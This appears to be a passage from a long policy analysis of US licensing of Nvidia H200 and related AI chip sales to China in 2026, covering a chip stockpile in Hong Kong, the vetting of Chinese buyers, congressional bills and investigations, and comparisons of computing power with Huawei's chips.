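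A gap this large gives people a strong reason to move chips out of the Hong Kong warehouses without permission. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not say how many or whether any came from the stockpile.

### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

Chinese companies also turned to a weaker Nvidia product that they could buy without the kind of license the H200 requires. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, worth over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). In total, Chinese customers ordered more than six million cards.

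Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500 for workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers. The card presumably stays under the 2023 rule's TPP limit of 4,800 for chips made for uses outside data centers, so it would have less than a third of the H200's computing speed. Neither the January rule's conditions nor the 25% tariff applies to it.

At these prices, the H200 costs about $1.70 per unit of TPP, compared with at least $2.40 for a card with a TPP below 4,800. Chinese companies presumably ordered the RTX Pro 5500 anyway because they thought they were more likely to receive it.

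Chinese customers may receive few of the cards they ordered. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Another said the company could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, half of the six million that Chinese customers alone had ordered. At 5% to 10%, Chinese buyers would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a much lower estimate, equivalent to about 60,000 cards.

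The orders probably overstate demand. A company that expects to receive a tenth of what it orders has good reason to order more than it needs, and it may cancel later. Beijing could also intervene, as it did in September 2025 when it told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Even so, Chinese companies had ordered more chips than Nvidia could make, although the chips were worse than the H200. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had lost interest in American chips.

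Nvidia blamed the situation on "outdated" US restrictions (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). The complaint is partly convincing for the RTX Pro 5500, since US limits shaped what Chinese customers could order. It is less convincing for the H200, which US officials had licensed in large numbers but Chinese officials were keeping out.

### Nvidia's revenue without China

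Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July. The August deliveries fell in the next quarter, which ended on October 25. Nvidia reported on November 17 that data center revenue rose to $107.6 billion in that quarter. At $27,000 each, the 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent would have brought in about $540 million, or 0.5% of that total. If five companies each received 10,000 chips before the quarter ended, the share would be about 1.3%.

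The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be a different matter, at about $16.2 billion. Reuters' sources did not say who owned them, but Nvidia's results offer a clue. In August, Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to October, plus or minus 2%, and assumed no data center computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion. Had Nvidia booked the whole stockpile as sales that quarter, its other revenue would have been:

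$115.8 billion − $16.2 billion = $99.6 billion

That would have been more than $6 billion below the low end of Nvidia's forecast, in a quarter when demand for its newer chips was very strong. So Nvidia probably had not recorded most of the stockpile as sold by late October. It may still have owned the chips, or its customers may have been free to refuse them until Beijing approved the imports.

Nvidia's total sales to Chinese customers were much larger than its H200 sales. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong in the six months to July, down from $13.6 billion a year earlier. The earlier figure included most or all of the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold before the April 2025 restriction, so its other sales to these customers grew. Some of those products may have gone to data centers outside China.

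On November 17, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, again assuming no data center computing revenue from China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Selling the whole Hong Kong stockpile at the reported price would add about 12% to the forecast revenue.

The forecast may still include the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia counts workstation products under edge computing, a separate category that brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October. The three Chinese companies' orders alone are worth more than a year of edge computing sales at that rate, although Nvidia expected to fill only a small part of them.

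Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, presented the results. Nvidia had announced Huang's resignation on November 12. Its board chair attributed it to the disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Nvidia lost the most prominent advocate of selling its chips to China while hundreds of thousands of them were stockpiled in Hong Kong.

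Nvidia could wait because permission to sell the H200 in China, though it still mattered, was much less important to the company than when Huang began lobbying for it. On the same earnings call, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from about 70% to about 75%, Kerravala reported. When the H20 restriction began in April 2025, Nvidia had expected to lose $8 billion of sales in a quarter, about 15% of what it would otherwise have sold. By late 2026, $8 billion would have been about 6% of its quarterly forecast.

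## How Chinese buyers were vetted

US law generally keeps export license applications confidential, so outsiders rarely learn who received a license or why. Three disclosures in the autumn of 2026 gave a partial view of the H200 approvals. The New York Times investigated some of the approved companies, The Information reported on pressure inside BIS, and Mast released BIS's licensing records.

### The companies BIS cleared

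People familiar with the approvals told the New York Times that BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, according to *NYT* (2026), Times of AI's summary of the newspaper's November 7 report. Reuters had counted about ten buyers in May. The November figure is higher partly because it includes companies that only handle the chips, such as server assemblers. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that BIS had also approved more buyers by July.

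About half of the two dozen are publicly known. The numbers from BIS's records are as of May 11 and may include AMD chips.

| Company | Role | Chips approved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | buyer | 150,000 | BIS records |
| Alibaba | buyer | 75,000 | BIS records |
| Baidu | buyer | 43,000 | BIS records |
| BYD | buyer | 4,000 | BIS records |
| ByteDance | buyer | up to 75,000 | unnamed sources |
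| JD.com | buyer | up to 75,000 | unnamed sources |
| Tesla Shanghai | buyer | tens of thousands | unnamed sources |
| ZTE unit | buyer | – | documents seen by Reuters |
| Maginfra | server maker | – | documents seen by Reuters |
| New Matrix | server assembler | – | New York Times |
| Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology | buyer or handler | – | New York Times |
| Shanghai Jiatang | buyer or handler | – | New York Times |
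| Lenovo | distributor | – | the company |

The Times' sources said BIS had approved tens of thousands of chips for BYD too, but the records show only 4,000. Either BIS approved more for the carmaker after May or the sources were imprecise. Tencent's 150,000 chips are twice the reported limit per buyer. The total may combine 75,000 from Nvidia with 75,000 from AMD, although officials had considered a single limit covering both companies' chips.

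ZTE, the subject of *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026), pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. The next year BIS cut it off from US suppliers for several months because it had lied about disciplining the employees involved. Under case-by-case review, officials can weigh such a history but don't have to refuse the license.

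Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, or 31%. McGuire said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He described the chips as already shipped, but BIS had only approved them. The Defense Department added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared them, though Tencent had been on it since January 2025.

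BIS approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that companies requested, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news site's account of the documents. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. A limit of 75,000 chips per buyer would by itself explain much of the reduction, and that limit applies whether or not officials have looked closely at the buyer.

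### Maginfra and Inspur

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Maginfra, a Beijing company that BIS had cleared to buy H200s, had an office that appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. That listing bars Inspur from taking part in H200 sales under the January rule.

Maginfra shares patents and staff with Inspur, China's biggest server maker, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). The shared staff are weak evidence, since any new Chinese server company would probably hire people from Inspur. The patents are stronger evidence because companies don't usually share inventions with an unrelated competitor. But neither fact establishes that Inspur controls Maginfra, or that Maginfra would pass H200s on to it.

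### New Matrix and Wise Road

BIS allowed New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. The company was founded around June 2025, 17 months before the Times wrote about it in November. Its registered address is in a new industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, where reporters found an unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company, according to *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of the Times article (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026). The park's property management office had no record of it.

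Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in Chinese corporate records for companies linked to Li Bin and the private equity firm he founded, Wise Road, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for companies associated with the firm. The records do not show that Wise Road owns or directs New Matrix. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

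An empty registered office isn't proof of a front, because many Chinese companies register at one address and work at another. But New Matrix's approved job was physical work on a large scale. If it handled the chips for just one buyer with the full allowance, it would have to build

75,000 ÷ 8 = 9,375 servers

with eight H200s in each. That takes a factory, or a contract with someone who has one. BIS could have asked where the factory was before approving the company, and a visit to the registered address would have raised the question immediately.

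The House Foreign Affairs Committee went further than the analysts, saying in its announcement that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales. According to J News Network, the committee's summary of the records named Maginfra, New Matrix and a third company, Aivres Systems, all of which appeared on multiple Nvidia applications. The summary attributed the concerns about diversion to public reports, so the committee confirmed that Nvidia planned to use these companies but added no independent evidence that they are fronts.

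How easily an assembler could divert chips depends on who owns them. If Tencent buys 75,000 H200s at about $27,000 each and sends them to an assembler, it will notice any that don't come back. If the assembler buys the chips itself, as BIS allowed Maginfra to do, there is no outside customer to notice missing chips. A buyer could also be part of the scheme. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she worried that "neither the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the due diligence needed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

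The Times also reported that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. These ties could matter more than an empty office, depending on who owns whom and how large the stake is. A military supplier that controls a cloud company can probably use that company's chips, while one with a small stake may have no more access than any other customer.

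### Pressure on BIS staff

Kessler reportedly pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales quickly. That would not be improper in itself, since the regulations set deadlines and exporters had complained about delays since the H20 licenses of 2025. More seriously, two of The Information's three unnamed sources alleged that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports despite objections from other departments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

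Even that could be legal, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, who can overrule the other departments unless they appeal. If Kessler's staff followed this procedure, the other departments lost an argument or chose not to appeal. If the staff issued licenses without giving them the chance to appeal, BIS broke its own rules. The sources' claim is consistent with either possibility.

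It is also unclear whether the pressure affected the companies the Times investigated. In November, The Information's sources said the pressure had occurred in "recent months", but BIS had approved the 879,868 chips by May 11, and documents showed by mid-July that Maginfra had clearance. The pressure may therefore have come too late to explain many of the approvals that critics object to most.

### The replies

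A BIS spokesman told the Times that the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. These figures concern enforcement, but the Times was asking how BIS had approved the companies. Licensing officers do that work, and BIS had lost nearly a fifth of them. Penalties also work best on companies with assets or business in the United States, and a 17-month-old assembler in Beijing may have neither.

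After Mast released the records, the Commerce Department pointed to the January rule and its "significant additional national security-related requirements", AsiaOne reported. That description is accurate but does not explain how officials applied the requirements to New Matrix or Maginfra.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". That may be true of China's long-term plans, but research that Horowitz cited showed its military looking for Nvidia chips anyway. Rizzo also said that Beijing had strictly limited H200 imports. This better answers fears about how the chips have been used so far, since few had reached the mainland.

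Nvidia has also stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China, Kress said on the November 17 earnings call, according to Stanciuc. Two days later, Nvidia described its licenses as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes" and repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s there. If Nvidia doesn't resume shipments, New Matrix may never assemble a server with newly shipped chips, but someone could still move the H200s already in Hong Kong across the border.

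AMD said only that it follows US export law and maintains "rigorous processes" for compliance.

### The certifications that should have caught the problems

Each reported problem falls under one of the January rule's certifications, but the binding text often allows an exporter to certify truthfully and still miss the problem.

| Reported problem | Relevant certification | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
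| Empty offices of Maginfra and New Matrix | buyer's physical security and customer screening | the exporter only has to describe them, and an assembler may not be the ultimate consignee |
| Links to Inspur and Wise Road | no company on the Entity List takes part | shared staff, patents or owners don't put a company on the list |
| Yindun's and Jiatang's ties to military suppliers | no military users | an ownership tie alone doesn't make a company a military user |
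| Four buyers on the Defense Department's list | no military users | the rule does not refer to that list |
| 300,000 approved AMD chips | 50% cap | officials can approve more than the cap |

The gap for assemblers seems especially important. The screening and security certifications apply to the ultimate consignee. If New Matrix only built servers for Tencent, Nvidia could describe Tencent's guards and customer checks in detail without certifying anything about the building where workers would install the chips. BIS could close this gap with a condition in the license, and Lutnick said the license terms were very detailed.

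BIS should have known from the license application who owned New Matrix, but to check for links to listed companies, officials would also have had to search Chinese corporate records for the owners' other companies, as the Times did. BIS's suspended rule on majority-owned companies might not have changed the result, because nobody has shown that Wise Road or Inspur owns half of either company. Nvidia also had reason to look more closely, since BIS has long advised exporters to treat a customer with little or no business background as a warning sign.

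On November 19 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that requires chip exporters, foundries and data centers to check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. But the new control in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centers outside China that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It is meant to help determine whether a customer in a country such as Malaysia is Chinese. Most H200 buyers in China are clearly Chinese, so officials reviewing those sales need to know which Chinese people and companies are behind the buyers.

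AsiaOne and J News Network both identify the AMD chips in the records as MI325Xs, which makes it more likely that BIS approved far more than the 50% cap allows. IFP may have badly underestimated AMD's American sales, or BIS may have expected AMD to ship only some of the chips. If neither is true, officials must have had an exceptional reason they have not made public.

### What remains confidential

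Mast's release shows how many chips BIS approved and for whom, but much less about how officials decided. The other departments' recommendations would show whether anyone objected to Maginfra or New Matrix. The full license terms would show whether BIS required inspections of the assemblers or limited what they could do with the chips. Public information also doesn't show whether American officials tried to visit either company before approving it. A visit would have required cooperation from China's Ministry of Commerce, and a refusal would have been a reason for caution.

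The companies had asked for about 2.56 million more chips than BIS approved. If officials rejected those applications because of who the buyers were, the vetting was stricter than the Times' findings suggest. If they only cut large orders to 75,000 chips or had not yet decided on the applications, the low approval rate is little evidence of how carefully they checked buyers.

The released summary also ends at May 11. Later licenses would show whether approvals sped up when Kessler was reportedly pressing his staff, and how many of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had a licensed buyer.

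## Congress's response

Export license applications are confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to show them to a congressional committee that oversees exports if its chairman or ranking minority member asks. The committee may publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that withholding it is against the national interest.

Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but none of this obliges BIS to refuse a license. Congress would have to pass a law to do that, and either the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

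Many bills never get a vote of their own, so lawmakers try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces. Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A president who wants to block one provision has to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But opponents can remove a provision fairly easily, because a few senior members negotiate the final text and everyone else votes on the whole package.

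### Letters to the Commerce Department

Moolenaar had asked Lutnick to provide the evidence behind the H200 decision by January 15, 2026, which turned out to be the day the new rule took effect. Banks and Warren wrote in March to ask for a pause in licenses, and Coons wrote in May to object to selling these chips to any Chinese company. Lutnick is not known to have publicly answered any of the three letters. BIS evidently did not pause licenses for long, since it had approved more buyers by July.

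Kessler said in July that the department had given Congress a list of H200 applications and their status. The list was confidential, so members who read it could not name the buyers in public unless a full committee agreed.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act: congressional review of chip sales

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. The official record, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025), lists six other sponsors, all Republicans. Democrats including Meeks, Kamlager-Dove and Brad Sherman joined later, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.

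The bill copies the process Congress has used since 1976 to review arms sales, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) explains. Before issuing a license, the Commerce Department would have to send it to Congress and wait 30 days. During that time, Congress could block the license by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The review would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), so it would include the H200 and the MI325X.

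The House bill would also end existing licenses and deny new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on January 21 with bipartisan support. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the committee's text would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

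The bill divided Republicans among themselves more than it divided them from Democrats. Mast argued that technologies that shift military power need congressional oversight. Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill before the vote, and conservative influencers attacked it, though Lawfare reported that the national security establishment praised it.

To block a sale under the review, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated Congress's authority when it described the review as "veto power." Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

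Banks introduced the Senate version, *S. 4456* (2026), on April 30 with fellow Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. The bill would require the Commerce Department to make certifications and notify Congress 30 days before approving a license, according to FDD Action. It would also ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

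If the House bill had become law in January, it would have delayed the H200 licenses but probably not stopped them. BIS had not yet issued any for the bill to cancel. The temporary denial would have lasted until the administration submitted its strategy, at a time of its own choosing. After that, Congress would have regularly received licenses to review. BIS had approved 21 applications by May 11, or about two a week if they all came after the first license in late February. Blocking even one would probably have required a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

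An extra 30 days would hardly have affected deliveries, because Beijing let almost no H200s in before August. The bigger change would have been that congressional committees saw each license a month before it took effect. If the licenses named New Matrix and Maginfra, staff could have looked into the two companies while BIS could still deny the licenses.

### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

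Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, formally the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), on November 6, 2025, before Trump's H200 decision. Fellow Republicans Cotton and Dave McCormick joined him, as did Democrats Warren, Coons and Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. Under the bill, a company seeking a license to sell advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern would have to certify that American buyers had priority. In *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*, Smith (2025) describes this as a right of first refusal for US companies and universities.

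The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, as did Anthropic. All three are American companies that need huge numbers of AI chips, so they had a commercial interest in getting priority over other buyers.

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, saying its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips. *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, argued that the bill could harm American innovation by limiting chip companies' access to profitable markets abroad. The Brookings Institution commentary *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* favored more clean energy for data centers and efforts to attract AI engineers, though neither would do much for American startups waiting for chips that year.

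The Senate included an earlier version of the GAIN AI Act in its defense bill for fiscal 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing, according to Faisal. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him. The GAIN AI Act is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to add to the fiscal 2027 package.

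Its main idea survived in the January rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. A right of first refusal would probably not have kept Nvidia's existing H200s out of China either, because few Americans still wanted them. At the late 2025 rate of 23,000 H100s and H200s a quarter, selling Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 would have taken more than seven years:

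700,000 ÷ 23,000 = about 30 quarters

Newly made H200s are a harder case, because their memory could have been used in Blackwells. If American buyers' priority covered that memory and the factory capacity, the Act could have blocked most new production for China. If it covered only finished H200s, the Act would have been weaker than the January rule. However, BIS would have had less freedom to interpret a statute loosely than it has with its own rule.

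### The Chip Security Act: location checks on exported chips

Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025, and Cotton sponsored the Senate version. According to Legis1, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips before export, starting with location verification. A version that Huizenga filed as a defense bill amendment in August 2025 allowed a year (House Rules Committee, 2025).

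One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method works only if the chip is running and connected to a network.

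The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, and Legis1 give the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The week before, prosecutors had charged a Super Micro co-founder with diverting Nvidia chips to China, which made the bill seem more urgent. Seventeen Republicans and 13 Democrats backed it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

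Huizenga and Moolenaar both said the bill supported the White House's AI Action Plan, which had recommended location verification. This made the bill harder for the administration to oppose than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit the president's control over licenses.

The Chip Security Act would not have blocked the H200 sales. If it had passed when Huizenga introduced it, the 180 days would have ended in November 2025, and Nvidia would have needed to add location checks before exporting any H200s under the January rule. But the licensed chips are allowed to be in China, so a signal from China would not indicate a violation unless the license named a particular site. Timing would also be a poor way to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, which are so close that the delays differ by a fraction of a millisecond. The checks would be more useful for chips that are supposed to be in Malaysia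 or Texas.

Location checks could also have made Beijing less willing to allow H200 imports. Two months after Huizenga introduced his bill, China's internet regulator cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, so the bill may have hurt Nvidia's sales in China without becoming law.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reported. Nvidia's requirement would partly achieve what the bill calls for, but it may not cover Alibaba and Tencent, which are not usually counted as neoclouds.

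### Investigations in November and December

In November, the debate in Congress shifted from the H200 licenses to Huang. He had admitted to an affair, reportedly with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) cites press reports that the US government believed the executive had spied for China. The reports did not establish that the relationship influenced the H200 decision, but Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls. Moolenaar wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced Huang's views, and through them US policy.

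Leaders of both parties supported an inquiry. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said the Senate should look into Huang's possible influence on AI and chip policy, but warned against assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump. Schumer asked what Trump had known when he invited Huang onto Air Force One in May. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries called for a classified briefing.

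On November 12, committee chairmen sent a round of letters:

- Mast, Moolenaar and House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford asked Huang for a closed-door interview on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, for one the next day.
- Mast asked Kessler to testify on December 3.
- Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Huang to testify on December 3 and Lutnick on December 10.

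Lutnick backed out of the December 10 hearing, then agreed to a closed-door interview, and finally agreed to testify in public on December 17, according to Faisal's *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (2026). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed authorizing a subpoena in case he didn't appear. The Senate Banking Committee approved the proposal by voice vote on December 3, and no senator objected aloud.

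The vote came at the end of more than three hours of questioning. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Warren tried to keep attention on the policy, saying the main questions were how Huang had increased Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and why the government had allowed it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

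### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate had planned since July to add the three chip bills to its defense bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that committee leaders agree on in advance. On July 14, Sen. Jim Banks's office announced that the defense bill would include his AI OVERWATCH Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The amendment would also include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Two days later, Chow (2026) reported Beijing's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

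The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, while the Senate's remained stalled, according to MeriTalk. The delay gave opponents of the chip provisions time to campaign against them. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should leave them out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

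By December, the companies had lost most of their support in the key committees. Scott had not publicly backed the bills before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, he approved adding all three to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

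The AI OVERWATCH Act had changed along the way:

| Version | Strongest chips | H200 and similar chips |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | Blackwell ban for at least two years | existing licenses ended, temporary denial, then 30-day review |
| Senate bill, April | ban on the most capable chips | Commerce certifications and 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Defense package, December (reported) | Blackwell-class ban for at least 18 months | 30 days for Congress to block a license |

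The package also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in data centers abroad, a provision McCormick supported. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The MATCH Act would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls with US controls. Negotiators had softened its servicing rules, so companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright.

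Banks says the Blackwell ban would put Trump's own policy into law, but it would also limit what Trump could offer Beijing. In November 2025, Bessent suggested that Blackwell sales might be possible in one or two years. If Trump signs the package in December 2026, an 18-month ban would block them until mid-2028. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain.

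The ban would not cover the H200. If the final text leaves existing licenses in force, licensed buyers could take delivery of the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong without a new review by Congress. If it cancels those licenses, as the House bill would, and Nvidia still owns most of the chips, delivering them to Chinese customers would probably require new licenses.

As of December 4, Congress had not voted on the package, and leaders expected to release its text within days. Control of Congress changes hands in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not become law by then.

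## How much computing power the chips add

The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Nvidia produces that much computing power in about ten days. Both comparisons use estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Both sides of the debate can cite accurate numbers because the stockpile is large compared with China's production but small compared with what American companies are buying.

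Researchers usually add up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H200 has the same peak speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, and differences in these can reverse a ranking based on speed.

### The chips compared

The table uses manufacturers' ratings. Those for Huawei's Ascend chips come mostly from Epoch AI.

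| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4,000 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4,800 | 2024 |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,600 | 1.3 | 256 | 6,000 | late 2024 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | 2.3 | up to 192 | 8,000 | late 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 288 | 8,000 | 2025 |
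| Nvidia Rubin | about 17,500 | 8.8 | 288 | 22,000 | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 0.8 | 128 | 3,200 | 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.5 | 128 | 1,600 | early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4,000 | late 2026 |

The 910C has no native support for the 8-bit format that the other chips use, so its figure is twice its 16-bit speed.

On these ratings, Huawei's 2026 chips are slower than the 910C, as critics of the H200 sales had predicted. Each 910C contains two pieces of processor silicon of about 665 square millimeters, and TSMC made many of these pieces. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, and it shrank the pieces in the 950 to about 400 square millimeters. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

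The H200 is about 32% faster than the 910C and has 50% more memory bandwidth, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The H200 is twice as fast as either version of the 950. But Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H200, so the administration's description of the H200 as "lagging" was much more accurate at the end of 2026 than when Sacks first used it.

The ranking also depends on how many bits the chips use for each number. Developers increasingly run finished models with 4-bit numbers, which the newest chips process faster. The Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and the B300 does 13,500 trillion. The H200 has no 4-bit mode, so it runs these models at its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion. For 4-bit models, the 950DT roughly matches the H200's rated speed and has about five-sixths of its memory bandwidth.

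### Memory, networking and software

The H20 is the clearest case of a chip that H100-equivalents undervalue. China legally bought about 1.5 million of them, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed count by a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The result depends on what one measures:

- by computing speed, 1.5 million × 0.15 = about 225,000 H100s
- by memory bandwidth, 1.5 million × 4,000 ÷ 3,350 = about 1.8 million H100s

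By the same calculation, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal 600,000 H100s in speed and about 860,000 in bandwidth. They would add more than twice the training speed of all of China's H20s, but only about half the inference bandwidth. This fits Beijing's reported policy of reserving H200 imports for training.

Huawei has split its own inference chips in a similar way. A chip first processes the user's whole question at once, a stage called prefill that depends mainly on computing speed. It then generates the answer, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it memory that is probably cheaper and slower, saving its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT.

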